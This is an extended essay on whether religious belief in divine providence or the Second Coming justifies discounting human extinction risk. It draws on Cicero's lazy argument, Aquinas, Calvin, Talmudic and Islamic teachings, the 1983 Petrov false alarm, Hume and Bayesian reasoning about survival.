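Christianity Today's *Has God Lost Control?* makes an uncompromising case for the second premise to readers frightened by weapons that could turn any part of the globe into a battlefield. It argues that if God's purpose failed, he would not be completely sovereign, and that a God who is not completely sovereign is a contradiction in terms. It therefore calls it unimaginable that he would abandon creation and let it collapse.

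Even if all of that is true, the third premise is doubtful. According to the same article, God will judge the world and bring about new heavens and a new earth, so his purpose does not require the present order to last. The article also describes the crucifixion as both the greatest concentration of evil in history and the means by which God saved humanity. If God achieved his purpose by letting people kill his Son, he might also achieve it through a catastrophe that he could have prevented. And since Christians believe that the dead will rise, God could still bring people to know him after human extinction.

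A defender might answer that God's purpose includes human history on earth, since he told people to fill the earth and Jesus told his followers to make disciples of all nations. But neither command specifies how long history should last. People have already filled much of the earth, and someone could think God's purpose for history was nearly complete. A believer who accepts the argument can be sure God will get what he wants, but still needs some way to find out whether he wants another century of human history.

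Riedener considers a version of this argument, in which Christ's redemption of mankind would have been futile if God let people burn up two thousand years later. He replies that God moves in mysterious ways, and that if all the misery people know about is compatible with providence, it must at least be possible that God would allow extinction too.

This reply refutes anyone who claims certainty, but it does not show that extinction is likely. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people or more, yet enough survived for history to continue. A believer can consistently hold that God permits terrible evils within history but would not permit one that ended it. The mystery of God's reasons doesn't favour either side, because someone who cannot tell what God would permit has no grounds for predicting extinction or for ruling it out.

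Riedener also replies, on practical grounds, that even if every road accident accords with God's will, Christians still have to stop at red lights and check their brakes as carefully as everyone else. They may take comfort in God's will and trust that God will reward their diligence, but that comfort concerns the ultimate meaning of events and does not imply that no accident will happen. Riedener sees no reason to treat extinction differently.

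The philosopher Dominic Roser suggested that Christianity warrants giving up some control over events. Riedener was unsure whether Roser would let Christians check their brakes half as often as atheists. He thought any such middle position unstable, because God's existence should either leave the need for caution unchanged or remove it entirely. This seems too strict. God has not promised anyone a safe journey to work, but a believer may think he has promised that humanity will survive. She could then trust him about extinction and still check her brakes. The comparison with driving therefore works only if there is no specific promise about extinction. Even if there is one, inferring that precautions are useless would repeat the mistake known since antiquity as the lazy argument.

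### The Second Coming

Some Christians draw the following inference from the creeds:

1. Christ will return to judge the living and the dead.
2. The living are people who are still alive on earth when he returns.
3. So there will be people on earth when he returns.
4. Humanity will therefore not die out before then.

For most Christians this is a better argument than the other two, because it relies on a belief that many of them recite every Sunday and concerns human beings in particular. Paul also tells the Thessalonians that those "who are alive, who are left" will meet the Lord together with the dead. Muslims could argue similarly from a saying of Muhammad in the collection *Sahih Muslim*, that the last hour will come only upon the worst of people, since this also requires somebody to be alive.

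The second premise is the easiest to question. Augustine accepted the ordinary reading of "the living and the dead" but allowed another, on which the living are the righteous and the dead are the unrighteous. In the supplement to the *Summa*, which followers of Aquinas compiled from his earlier work, the safer opinion is that everyone will die before the resurrection, including those still alive at the end. An orthodox Christian can therefore believe that every human being will at some point be dead. But on this view the last deaths are part of the end itself, which leaves no room for a long period in which the earth is empty of people. Paul's words to the Thessalonians are also harder to reinterpret than the creed.

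Even if the argument is sound, it does not establish when Christ will return. He could return in a million years, or an hour after a nuclear war had begun. In the same chapter of Matthew that Shimkus quoted, Jesus describes a time of distress worse than any before it. He says that nobody would survive if God did not cut those days short, but that God will do so for the sake of his chosen people. Many scholars think these words refer at least partly to the Roman siege of Jerusalem in AD 70. If they refer to the end of history, they are the nearest thing in the Bible to a statement that God will step in before everyone dies. But even on that reading, God steps in only after a disaster has killed a great many people.

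Riedener reads the Bible's visions of the end as evidence that people might destroy themselves. He says that scripture contains many more grim prospects of extinction than promises of a boundless future. In Revelation 20:8, Satan gathers the nations from the four corners of the earth for battle, and in verse 11 the earth and the heavens flee away. Riedener concludes that human-made extinction is "a very live option". But he omits verse 9, in which God destroys the armies with fire from heaven as they surround his people. Someone who takes the passage as a forecast should therefore expect God to end the war. The passage is better evidence that a terrible war is compatible with providence than that humans will cause their own extinction.

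### Could humanity fail before the end?

In *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, a Catholic priest studying for a doctorate at Durham University doubts that believers may assume humanity will last until the Second Coming. He argues that the power to annihilate humanity was unthinkable while the Church was forming its doctrines. He notes that Aquinas mentioned a universe without human beings only as an impossible supposition. Now that people have this power, he thinks theologians have to take it into account. He appeals to John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century theologian who argued that doctrine can develop without changing its principles.

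His argument has two steps. The first is that the date of the end is not fixed. He takes this from *When the Son of Man Didn't Come* (2017), which Christopher Hays and other scholars wrote to explain why Christ had not returned as soon as the first Christians expected. Jesus says the end will come after the gospel has reached all nations, and that even he does not know the hour. According to the second letter of Peter, God is waiting because he wants everyone to repent. Justin Martyr, in the second century, believed God was delaying the destruction of the world for the sake of the Christians, and Tertullian wrote that Christians prayed for the end to be postponed. If prayer and repentance can change the date, it depends partly on what people do.

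In the second step, the priest compares humanity to a single person. God may call a young person to some task, and the young person may waste the opportunity. Even Augustine, who taught that perseverance in faith is entirely God's gift, held that someone who does not persevere fails by his own fault. The priest thinks humanity may likewise have a calling and may fail in it. Extinction would then be a human act, not the divine conclusion that scripture foretells. He warns against treating the Second Coming as a safety net for whenever people are about to destroy themselves.

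The first step supports the second less than he needs. A date can be flexible even if the event is certain, as when a teacher waits for the whole class to arrive before starting the lesson. If God postpones the end until the gospel has reached everyone, he might also keep people alive until then. Justin's remark suggests that God does, since Justin thought God was preserving the world for the Christians' sake.

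The main objection came from a reader who had grown up Catholic and left the faith. The reader argued that people and the church must still be alive when Christ returns, quoting the creed, Paul's letter to the Thessalonians, and Christ's promise that the gates of Hades will not prevail against his church. The reader thought that giving up this belief meant giving up something central to Christianity, because believers define themselves partly by their expectation of Christ's return.

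The priest answered that his view only extends what Christians already believe about individuals to the whole species. People of deep faith still look both ways before they cross the road. Theologians have many accounts of how a person can fail to live up to God's hopes despite providence, and he was optimistic that they could do the same for humanity as a whole. He accepted that the discovery would have massive implications for theology, but did not think it would be fatal.

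The critic replied that the two cases differ in what God has revealed. Scripture teaches that some individuals will be lost, so theologians have to explain how that can be true. It never teaches that the species might be lost before Christ returns, and several passages seem to rule this out. On this view, God has declared that Christ will find people alive, rather than merely hoping for it.

The critic has the better case on the texts. The priest could say that the biblical writers had no idea that people might end their own species, so their silence proves little, but the passages about Christ's return do bear on the question. A better defence would be that God's announcements can carry unstated conditions, as Jonah's warning to Nineveh did. In Jeremiah 18, God says that he will relent if a nation he has threatened repents, and that he will reconsider the good he intended for a nation if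 it does evil. A Christian could read the promise of a surviving humanity in the same way. But she would have to explain why the return of Christ is not conditional too, and few Christians would accept that it might never happen.

### Accounts of God that offer less of a guarantee

The critic's objection assumes that God knows how history will turn out and can make it turn out that way. Several modern thinkers have given up one or both ideas.

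Open theists have to give up the least to accept that humans could go extinct. In *The Openness of God* (1994), Clark Pinnock and four other evangelical scholars argued that God knows everything there is to know, but that this doesn't yet include people's future free choices. In their view, God wants people to love him freely, so he risks their refusal. If so, he may have created humans without knowing whether they would build weapons that could kill everyone, or use them.

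In open theism, God is still all-powerful and can promise whatever he intends to do himself. Gregory Boyd, another open theist, compares him to a chess master who cannot foresee each of his opponent's moves but is certain to win. Open theists can therefore accept the argument from the Second Coming and expect God to step in if extinction threatens. But they have to give up the belief that God foresaw each disaster and gave it a place in his plan. They also have difficulty explaining detailed prophecies, such as Jesus's prediction that Peter would deny him three times before the cock crowed. Many evangelicals thought this was too much to give up, and in 2001 the Evangelical Theological Society voted to affirm that God has complete knowledge of the future.

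Hans Jonas, whose mother died at Auschwitz, argued in the lecture *The Concept of God after Auschwitz* (1984) that God cannot be completely good, completely powerful and also intelligible to human beings. A good God with unlimited power would have stopped the murders unless he had reasons that nobody could understand. Jonas thought that Jews could not give up God's goodness, and that they could not accept a wholly hidden God, since they believe he has revealed his commandments. He therefore rejected God's omnipotence. He also argued that unlimited power makes no sense, because power has to meet some resistance to be power.

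Jonas expressed this in a myth. In creating the world, God gave himself up to it completely and kept no power to steer it. Jonas borrowed from the kabbalists, Jewish mystics who taught that God had drawn back to make room for the world, but in his version God drew back entirely. God suffers with his creatures and cares about them, but at Auschwitz he was silent because he could not intervene. Such a God cannot save humanity from a nuclear war either, and people are responsible for his fate as well as their own. Jonas knew that this view rules out the mighty hand that brought Israel out of Egypt and any assurance that a Messiah will come. Many believers would also ask why they should pray to a God who cannot help.

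In *Theology for a Nuclear Age* (1985), Gordon Kaufman, a Mennonite theologian at Harvard, argued that nuclear weapons had created a religious situation that the biblical writers never imagined. Christians who believe that God controls history must think either that a nuclear war would be his will or that he will prevent one. Kaufman thought both beliefs weaken people's sense of responsibility. He regarded all ideas of God as products of the human imagination and thought theologians should revise any that become harmful. In his own revision, "God" stands for the physical, biological and historical forces that have produced human beings and may make them more humane.

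Forces of this kind cannot make promises, so all three arguments lose their first premise. But Kaufman's God also does not hear prayers, forgive anyone or raise the dead, and many Christians would say that Kaufman has replaced their religion with another one. His reasoning also has a gap. If belief in God's control makes people careless about nuclear war, that is a reason to worry about the belief, but not evidence that it is false. Jonas's argument is stronger because he begins with something that happened and asks what kind of God could have allowed it.

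### Which risks a believer could discount

A believer who accepts one of the arguments for survival could reasonably lower her estimate of some dangers, but not of others.

| Argument, if it is sound | Danger that becomes less likely | Dangers that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Promise, covering only God's own acts | Another worldwide flood sent by God | Everything that people might do |
| Promise, covering every cause | The destruction of all living things | A disease that kills only people; the collapse of civilisation |
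| Wise design | A natural system magnifying a small disturbance | Weapons and organisms that people design to do harm |
| Purpose | Extinction before God has finished with human history | Extinction afterwards; any disaster with survivors |
| Second Coming | Extinction before Christ returns | The death of billions; a catastrophe that his return cuts short |

None of the arguments lowers the risk that civilisation will collapse, and two of them could raise it. The essay *Christians and effective altruism*, a review of an introduction to effective altruism for Christian readers, suggests that God might bring about a collapse if that were the only way to stop an engineered pandemic from killing everyone. Suppose a secular forecaster gives extinction a 10 percent chance this century and a permanent collapse with some survivors another 10 percent. If God turns every would-be extinction into such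 a collapse, the chance of extinction falls to zero, but the chance of collapse rises to 20 percent. The total existential risk stays at 20 percent, because it includes permanent collapse.

The essay therefore asks whether Christians should give priority to dangers that would force God into such a choice. He could keep large asteroids away from the earth without harming anyone, whereas stopping a pandemic might require something drastic. This is speculative, since an all-powerful God could presumably also make a virus harmless. The essay's other, more practical suggestion is that Christians who rule out extinction should worry more about how good the future will be, for instance whether artificial intelligence might lock in the wrong values or gradually take power from humans.

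A believer should also allow for the chance that she has misread the promise. Riedener cites an informal poll from 2008 in which experts put the chance of extinction this century at 19 percent. If a Christian starts from that figure and is 90 percent sure that God guarantees human survival, her estimate of the risk falls to 1.9 percent, which is an expected loss of about 150 million of the eight billion people alive. To lower the risk to the one in 100,000 of the laboratory example, she would have to be more than 99.99 percent sure of her interpretation. That much confidence seems hard to justify, since Christians have disagreed about these passages for almost two thousand years.

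## Why trust in God does not replace precaution

A believer who was certain that God guaranteed humanity's survival might conclude that safeguards against extinction are a waste of effort. Ancient philosophers called this kind of reasoning the lazy argument and explained what was wrong with it.

### The sick man and the doctor

Cicero discusses the argument in *On Fate*, which Logic Museum reproduces in Latin and English. It runs:

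1. If it is your fate to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is your fate not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is your fate.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero noticed that the argument reaches the same conclusion if we replace "it is your fate" with "it has always been true." A believer therefore can't avoid the problem by saying that God only foresees the future and does not fix it. An atheist faces the same problem if she thinks there is already a fact about whether humanity will survive this century.

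Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, replied that some events can happen only together with others. If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, nobody can add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman". Milo cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. In the same way, fate may include both the patient's recovery and the doctor's visit. Cicero's translator calls such events "condestinate".

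Chrysippus contrasted them with simple events, which happen whatever anyone does. Cicero's example is that Socrates will die on a certain day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls this a bad example, because the day Socrates dies depends on what he does. A better example is that Socrates will die at some time, which no doctor can change.

Christians adopted this reply. Fergusson notes that early Christian writers rejected some kinds of fatalism because they thought these made people irresponsible. In the third century, Origen, in *Against Celsus*, answered a pagan critic who said that Jesus's prediction of his betrayal had to come true, so God had turned a companion into a traitor. Origen replied that a prediction does not cause the event and that Judas could have acted differently. He repeated the argument about the sick man and added the parody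 that if it is decreed that you will have children, you will have them whether or not you sleep with a woman. He also distinguished what will happen from what must happen, so a Christian who follows him could know that humanity will survive and still believe that it could have died out.

The German philosopher Leibniz argued in *Theodicy* that voluntary actions and their results happen only through what people do. He believed God took everyone's prayers into account before ordering the world, so the old advice to pray and work still holds. He thought it a mistake to neglect one's business or give up praying because the outcome is already certain. He also recommended what he called Christian fate, which *Leibniz's Theodicy (1706)* explains as the belief that people "have to do with a good master". A person should do whatever seems most in line with God's commands before an event, and only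 afterwards accept the result as God's will.

Some ancient critics attacked fate itself. Carneades, a head of Plato's Academy, argued that if earlier causes produce everything, then everything is necessary and nothing is in our power. He concluded that, since some things are in our power, not everything happens by fate. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one of Alexander's own versions of the lazy argument as a real difficulty for the Stoics. But a believer who is certain of humanity's survival need not think that everything else is fixed. Even if it is, precautions can still work, just as brakes stop a car even if the driver was always going to press the pedal.

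### Where the argument fails

The mistake is in the words "whether or not". The first two premises assume that if something will happen, it would happen whatever anyone did. But a patient who will recover may recover only because the doctor comes. Likewise, "humanity will survive" does not imply that humanity would survive if every laboratory removed its safeguards.

One reader who commented on *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk* used his own comment as an example. While writing it, he was absolutely certain that he would finish it, but he could finish it only by writing. The former Catholic who had criticised the essay replied that this example leaves out the Christian belief that God acts in the world, which makes providence more than a forecast of what people will do.

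A serious objection to using Chrysippus's reply is that God might guarantee survival by stepping in whenever people failed. Humanity would then survive whether or not anyone took precautions, and its survival would be a simple event in Chrysippus's sense. The Stoics illustrated this idea by comparing a person to a dog tied to a cart, which ends up in the same place whether it runs along or is dragged.

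People who trust God to preserve humanity still have reason to take precautions. In the book of Esther, a Persian official plans to kill all the Jews in the empire, and Queen Esther can plead for them only by risking her life. Her cousin Mordecai tells her that if she keeps silent, deliverance will come from somewhere else, but she and her father's family will perish. He is sure that the Jews will be saved with or without her help, and he still thinks she should act. A guarantee that humanity will survive would likewise leave billions of people unprotected.

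Certainty that God would prevent extinction would, however, affect how believers divide their money and time, even if they did just as much work. Suppose a church can pay for one of two projects. Safeguards against pandemics would save about 200 people from ordinary outbreaks and slightly lower the chance of extinction. Clean water would save 300 people. The church might choose the safeguards if it thinks extinction is possible, but it should choose the water if it is certain that God would prevent it.

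The result is different if humanity will survive only because people take precautions. A government that somehow learned that humanity would survive would not know which safeguards would ensure it, so it could not safely cancel any of them. But if a single donor knows that everyone's efforts together will be enough, her own gift is unlikely to decide the outcome, and she may do more good elsewhere. A laboratory that controls the only safeguard on its own experiment cannot reason this way, because nobody else will supply the safeguard if it doesn't.

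### Secondary causes

Aquinas built Chrysippus's idea into his account of providence. He holds in the *Summa* that God arranges both what will happen and what will cause it. He uses this to explain prayer. People pray to obtain what God has arranged to give them through their prayers, not to change God's plan. A Christian can likewise say that people install a safety valve to obtain the protection God has arranged to give them through it. Aquinas did not think God needs this help. He says God gives creatures real power out of goodness, to share with them the dignity of being causes.

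In the *Summa Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas concluded that someone who could help himself by acting, but does nothing and waits for God's help, is a fool and is tempting God.

Calvin's version is a harder test because he held that God rules every event in detail. In the *Institutes of the Christian Religion* (book I, chapter 17), he describes people who think that if God has fixed the day of their death, it is pointless to avoid a road with robbers or send for a doctor. Calvin answers that the God who set the limits of a person's life also entrusted that person with its care and provided warnings and remedies. His opponents argue that precautions are useless against a fatal danger and unnecessary against any other. Calvin replies that a danger may not be fatal precisely because God has given them the means to overcome it.

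Calvin also thinks that if someone dies because the person responsible for him was careless, that person may not excuse himself by saying that God had already appointed the day of the death. He should regard the death as the result of his own negligence. A Calvinist engineer could therefore believe that God had planned every death in an accident and still hold herself responsible for it.

The doctrine is limited as a guide to policy because nobody can work out from secondary causes which precautions God wants, or how many. If a treaty prevents a war, God used the treaty to preserve people, but if no one signs it and war breaks out, that was also within God's plan. Calvin's reply removes an excuse for doing nothing, but people still need prudence to decide what to do.

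### Rules against counting on rescue

Jewish, Christian and Islamic texts also contain direct rules about trust in God and precaution. In Christian theology, the fault of presumption means relying on God's help in a way God has not promised. Aquinas gives the example of someone who expects forgiveness without repenting.

A related fault is putting God to the test, which Moses forbids in Deuteronomy 6:16. He reminds the Israelites of Massah, where they had demanded water in the desert and asked whether God was among them. In Matthew 4:5–7 the devil takes Jesus to the highest point of the temple and tells him to throw himself down, quoting the promise in Psalm 91 that God's angels will keep a person from striking his foot against a stone. Jesus answers with the verse from Deuteronomy. He refuses to create a danger so that God will have to keep the promise, though he does not say the promise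 is false. So even if God has promised to preserve humanity, a Christian may trust that promise but may not support a technology that would kill everyone unless God kept it.

Aquinas thought people could test God without meaning to, by doing something that has no other use. He compares a rider who gallops to escape his enemies with one who gallops for no purpose and is in effect testing the horse. He does not blame people who rely on God because they have no other resource, such as King Jehoshaphat, who faced an invading army and did not know what to do. A company that skips a safeguard to save money might not meet this definition of unintentional testing, because it has another purpose. Aquinas's remark about the man who could have helped himself fits the company better.

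In the Talmud (Shabbat 32a), Rabbi Yannai says that nobody should stand in a dangerous place and expect a miracle, because there may be no miracle, and if there is one, heaven will deduct it from his merits. The second reason holds even when the rescue is certain. In Ta'anit 20b, Rav Huna wanted to get his wine out of a house that was about to collapse. He brought in Rav Adda, trusting that God would not let the roof fall on such a good man, and kept him busy with a discussion until the wine was safe. The house then fell down. When Rav Adda found out, he was angry, because he agreed with Rabbi Yannai and Rav Huna had put him in danger without asking.

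Even a direct command from God doesn't make a dangerous place safe. In Pesachim 8b the rabbis say that people on their way to carry out a commandment come to no harm, but they make an exception where harm is common. They cite the prophet Samuel. When God sent him to anoint a new king, Samuel objected that King Saul would kill him if he heard about it. God responded with a precaution rather than a call for more faith, telling Samuel to take a heifer and say that he had come to offer a sacrifice.

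Deuteronomy 22:8 requires anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the roof, so that he does not bring bloodguilt on his house if someone falls. The school of Rabbi Ishmael, also in Shabbat 32a, inferred that the victim had been due to fall since the creation of the world, because the Hebrew text calls him "the one who falls" before he has fallen. They said the owner is still to blame, because God brings about bad things through guilty people. This goes further than Chrysippus, because the rabbis require the parapet even though they allow that the man might have fallen from some other roof.

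The best-known Islamic text on this point is a saying in al-Tirmidhi's collection. A man asks Muhammad whether he should tie his camel and trust God, or leave it loose and trust God. Muhammad tells him to tie it and trust God. Tirmidhi adds that an earlier critic rejected this report, but also mentions a similar one from another of Muhammad's companions.

A story in the more authoritative collection of al-Bukhari supports the same conclusion. Around 639 the caliph Umar was on his way to Syria when he learned that plague had broken out there and decided to turn back. One of his generals, Abu Ubayda, asked whether he was running away from God's decree. Umar said that he was running from God's decree to God's decree. He compared himself to a herdsman in a valley with one green side and one barren side, who grazes his camels by God's decree whichever side he chooses. Another companion then recalled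 that Muhammad had told people not to enter a land with plague, or to leave one if they were already there.

Leibniz used the name "Mahometan fate" for the belief that people need not avoid plague because the outcome is already settled. *Leibniz and the Religion of the Mohammadans* points out that he had read neither the Qur'an nor the hadith, the reports of Muhammad's words and deeds. Umar's decision shows that the name fits badly.

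### From one person to a state or a species

Most of these rules are about one person with a roof, a camel or a dangerous wall, but Umar was a ruler who decided for everyone travelling with him. *Sefer HaChinukh* also applies the rule to a nation in its discussion of the parapet. It says that even when God had commanded a war, the Israelites armed themselves and planned their battles as if they were relying on nature alone.

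Rabbi Yannai's first reason for not relying on a miracle, that it may not come, becomes stronger as more people are in danger. If one man waits under a wall for a miracle and none comes, his family and his town survive him, but extinction would leave no survivors. Rabbi Yannai's second reason, that a miracle reduces the merits of the person it saves, is harder to apply to extinction, because it is unclear whose merits heaven would reduce if God rescued the whole species.

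Rulers also have less right than private people to count on God. A martyr can accept death for herself, but a government cannot accept it for citizens who do not share its faith. Martin Luther made a similar point about plague in 1527. He criticised people who refused medicine and went wherever they liked to show their trust in God, and said that any of them who infected their neighbours were guilty of those neighbours' deaths.

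The Catholic priest who wrote about existential risk thinks the church should adapt now that humanity can destroy itself, and he finds support in the Gospel of Luke. Jesus first sends his disciples out with no bag, bread or money. Later, when their mission has become more demanding, he tells anyone who has a purse or a bag to take it. The comparison is reasonable, although Jesus was speaking to a small group at a particular moment and the passage gives no general rule about when to change.

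The law of the parapet binds the owner of a house, so it does not transfer completely to the earth, which has no human owner. It applies most clearly to whoever builds something dangerous and is much less useful for deciding who should pay to watch for asteroids. Rabbi Yannai's rule also depends on a person being able to walk away from the danger. A state that fears both a weapon and an enemy who has one may have no safe option, and then it has to compare the risks.

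### Roser and Riedener on giving up control

The Bible also tells of people who are right to give up means they already have. God makes Gideon send home all but 300 of his 32,000 soldiers. At the Red Sea, the Israelites must keep still while God fights for them. In *Effective Altruism and Religion* (2022), edited by Roser, Riedener and Huppenbauer, Roser and Riedener disagree in separate chapters about what such trust means for precaution.

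In *Control or surrender*, a shorter version of his chapter, Roser contrasts an engineer who fine-tunes every button on a complex machine with a child who trusts her parents. He thinks effective altruism encourages people to be like the engineer, and Christianity like the child. He suggests several reasons why God might want people to leave some of their power unused. God understands the world far better than they do, and people who try to do too much good may wear themselves out. Trust also teaches humility, since Gideon's 300 men could hardly boast of winning by their own strength.

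Roser calls these reasons speculative, but he thinks believers who take their trust in God seriously must behave differently from other people in some way, not just feel differently. He limits this claim by adding that Christianity clearly approves of planning and initiative. He also says that most people who give up control are acting without thinking rather than trusting God, and that a more deliberate approach would be an improvement for them.

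The longer chapter gives a further reason, which is that some matters may belong to God alone. Roser suggests that the lifespan of humanity might be one of them. Riedener, who had earlier been unsure, states in the published book that Roser disagrees with him about precaution and thinks Christians may take considerably fewer precautions against extinction than atheists.

Roser's suggestion about humanity's lifespan could support precaution, and his chapter does not say that trust in God replaces it. If only God may decide how long humanity lasts, a laboratory that risks ending it has taken over God's decision. A government that gives up a weapon gives up a source of power, much as Gideon did when he gave up soldiers. Roser's idea of surrender therefore fits well with restraint. It conflicts more with ambitious plans to manage every danger, such as permanent surveillance of all the world's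 laboratories.

The Sabbath is a counterexample to Riedener's claim that partial reliance on God is unstable. Observant Jews give up work on one day in seven, and in Leviticus 25 God promises a larger harvest to carry the Israelites through the year they leave their fields unsown. This reliance on God is partial, and it has lasted for more than two thousand years because the law sets its limits. But the rabbis ruled that people must break the Sabbath to save a life, even when the danger is uncertain.

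That exception supports Riedener on the most important point, that faith does not reduce the care believers owe to people their work could kill. Roser is right that faith can reduce how much believers try to achieve and how anxiously they try. An engineer can go home and sleep, as Psalm 127 advises, but only after she has tested the safeguard. Riedener adds that even if Roser were correct, such limited trust would arguably not undermine the practical case for reducing extinction risk. That is plausible if trust makes only a small difference to what Christians do, but not if it lets them take considerably fewer precautions, which is the view Riedener attributes to Roser.

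## Reading God's intentions from survival and disaster

Roser and Riedener disagree about how far believers may count on God's help in the future. Some people look to the past for an answer and conclude that God must have been protecting humanity, because it has lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 without destroying itself.

General Lee Butler came close to this view. The bookseller Blackwell's quotes his view that the world escaped a nuclear holocaust by "skill, luck, and divine intervention", and that it was "likely the latter in greatest proportion". Santa Clara University's *General Lee Butler* says he spent thirty-three years in the United States Air Force, commanded the country's strategic nuclear forces, and was a principal nuclear adviser to the president for three years. Butler recalled in *General Lee Butler Addresses the Canadian Network Against Nuclear Weapons* that he had to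 answer his telephone within three rings, day or night, and took part in a simulated missile threat exercise every month.

Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *General Lee Butler* quotes Butler as saying "We escaped disaster by the grace of God" and then "This has to end." After he retired, he campaigned to reduce the danger from the remaining weapons. But someone who accepts his explanation could conclude instead that a God who protected humanity through the Cold War will go on doing so.

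### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

According to *Nuclear Autumn* in the Claremont Review of Books, the world came closest to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the autumn of 1983 was the most dangerous time between that crisis and the war in Ukraine. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more.

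Petrov's job was to pass warnings up the chain of command, and the Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that an American surprise attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, not five, and he distrusted the satellite system because it was new. Ground radar showed nothing, but it could not have detected real missiles until several minutes later. Petrov said afterwards that he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

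Nobody knows how close the false alarm came to starting a war. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. A believer can say that God worked through Petrov's good sense, since on Aquinas's account of secondary causes God often acts through people. But Petrov's good sense also explains the outcome without a divine plan. And if God was arranging events to prevent a war, it is unclear why he allowed the alarm at all.

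### Hume on predicting from an unseen cause

Even if God prevented a war in 1983, people may not be able to infer from that what he will do next. David Hume gave the classic argument for this in *Of a Particular Providence and of a Future State*, section XI of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He attributes the argument to a friend, who imagines the Greek philosopher Epicurus defending himself before the people of Athens.

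The friend argues that if we know a cause only through its effects, we may credit it only with what it needed to produce them. If a ten-ounce weight rises on one side of a scale, the other side must hold more than ten ounces, but we have no reason to think it holds more than a hundred. Likewise, someone who infers a god from the order of the world may credit that god only with the wisdom and goodness the world displays. He cannot then reason back from the god to some better event that nobody has observed.

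Applied to the Cold War, the rule lets us infer at most a protector who has kept humanity alive so far. This protector also let two cities burn in 1945 and let a satellite mistake clouds for missiles. These events don't show that he will prevent the next war. People who infer God's intentions from events also tend to consider only the events that suit them. In August 1945 President Truman thanked God that the bomb had come to the Americans "instead of to our enemies". By the same reasoning, God must also have intended the Soviet Union to have the bomb it tested four years later.

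Hume objects to his friend's argument. If we see a half-finished building surrounded by bricks and tools, we infer a builder, and from the builder we infer that the work will soon be complete. The friend replies that this inference works because we know from long experience how builders behave, but we have only one universe to observe and no other gods to compare its maker with.

A believer might make the more modest claim that God will continue what he has been doing. In a note, Hume calls it "a very arbitrary supposition" that the same energy will operate at another time. His objection seems too strong, because people often expect a pattern to continue without understanding its cause. The friend treats past experience as the best guide to conduct, so he could accept eighty years without a nuclear war as some evidence about next year. He would deny only that adding God to the explanation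 strengthens the prediction.

The argument also applies only to people who know God through his works. The friend leaves aside priests' traditional teachings, so he does not refute someone who relies on a scriptural promise of survival. Such a person may already have some belief in God's protection, and can ask how much the events since 1945 should strengthen it.

### What eighty years of survival show

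If, without God's help, there were a 1 percent chance each year of a nuclear war that kills everyone, humanity's chance of surviving eighty years would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 percent. The 1 percent figure is only an illustration and is probably much too high, since most nuclear wars would leave survivors.

Now take a woman who began in 1945 with a 10 percent belief that God guarantees protection from such a war. If he does, survival was certain. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new degree of belief:

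0.10 × 1 ÷ (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.45) ≈ 0.20

Her belief has doubled, but she thinks it 80 percent likely that there is no guarantee, and in that case next year's risk is still 1 percent. Her expected risk for next year is therefore 0.8 percent, compared with 0.9 percent in 1945. She should put the chance of catastrophe over the next eighty years at about 44 percent.

The result depends on how dangerous the world was:

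| Yearly risk without protection | Chance of surviving 80 years | Belief in protection afterwards | Expected risk next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 92 percent | 11 percent | 0.09 percent |
| 1 percent | 45 percent | 20 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 5 percent | 2 percent | 87 percent | 0.65 percent |

Someone with Butler's experience might find the last row the most realistic. In that case, survival without God's protection would have been so unlikely that protection becomes the better explanation. Yet even a person who is 87 percent sure of God's protection faces a 0.65 percent risk next year, because the world is extremely dangerous if she is wrong.

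The table assumes she knows the yearly risk, which nobody does. Suppose she began with a 10 percent belief in protection and split the rest equally between a yearly risk of 1 percent and one of 0.1 percent. After eighty years, her belief in protection rises only to 14 percent, while her belief in the lower risk rises from 45 to 58 percent. So survival is mostly evidence to her that the danger was smaller than she had feared.

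God may also have protected humanity until now without guaranteeing future protection. That would explain the past eighty years as well as a permanent guarantee does, so she cannot determine which is true from humanity's survival, however long it lasts.

### Whether survivors can learn from survival

Some scholars think even this small change of belief is a mistake, because an observation selection effect biases the evidence. Only survivors can examine the evidence, so anyone who asks whether humanity has survived will find that it has, however great the danger was.

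The physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that the earth's survival for billions of years does not show that cosmic disasters are rare. They wrote it after physicists had studied whether collisions in a particle accelerator might destroy the earth. Even if disasters sterilised most planets every thousand years, the few observers in the universe would still live on planets that had escaped. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used evidence about when planets form. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, so the earth's relatively late formation suggests that such disasters are rare. Their method covers only disasters unconnected with human activity, so it cannot measure the risk of nuclear war.

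*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) describes the effect with two probabilities: P, the chance that a catastrophe happens, and Q, the chance that humans still exist afterwards. Suppose P is 50 percent and Q is 10 percent. Of a hundred planets like the earth, fifty have no catastrophe, and humans survive one on five others. Only 9 percent of these fifty-five planets have a catastrophe in their past, so observers who took that as the true rate would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, that percentage does too, so the past appears perfectly safe.

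Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the conclusion that people therefore underestimate the danger. He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not have had different evidence. He considers a woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only long fish. Normally she can infer nothing about small fish from this. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its wide holes are good evidence that the pond has no small ones.

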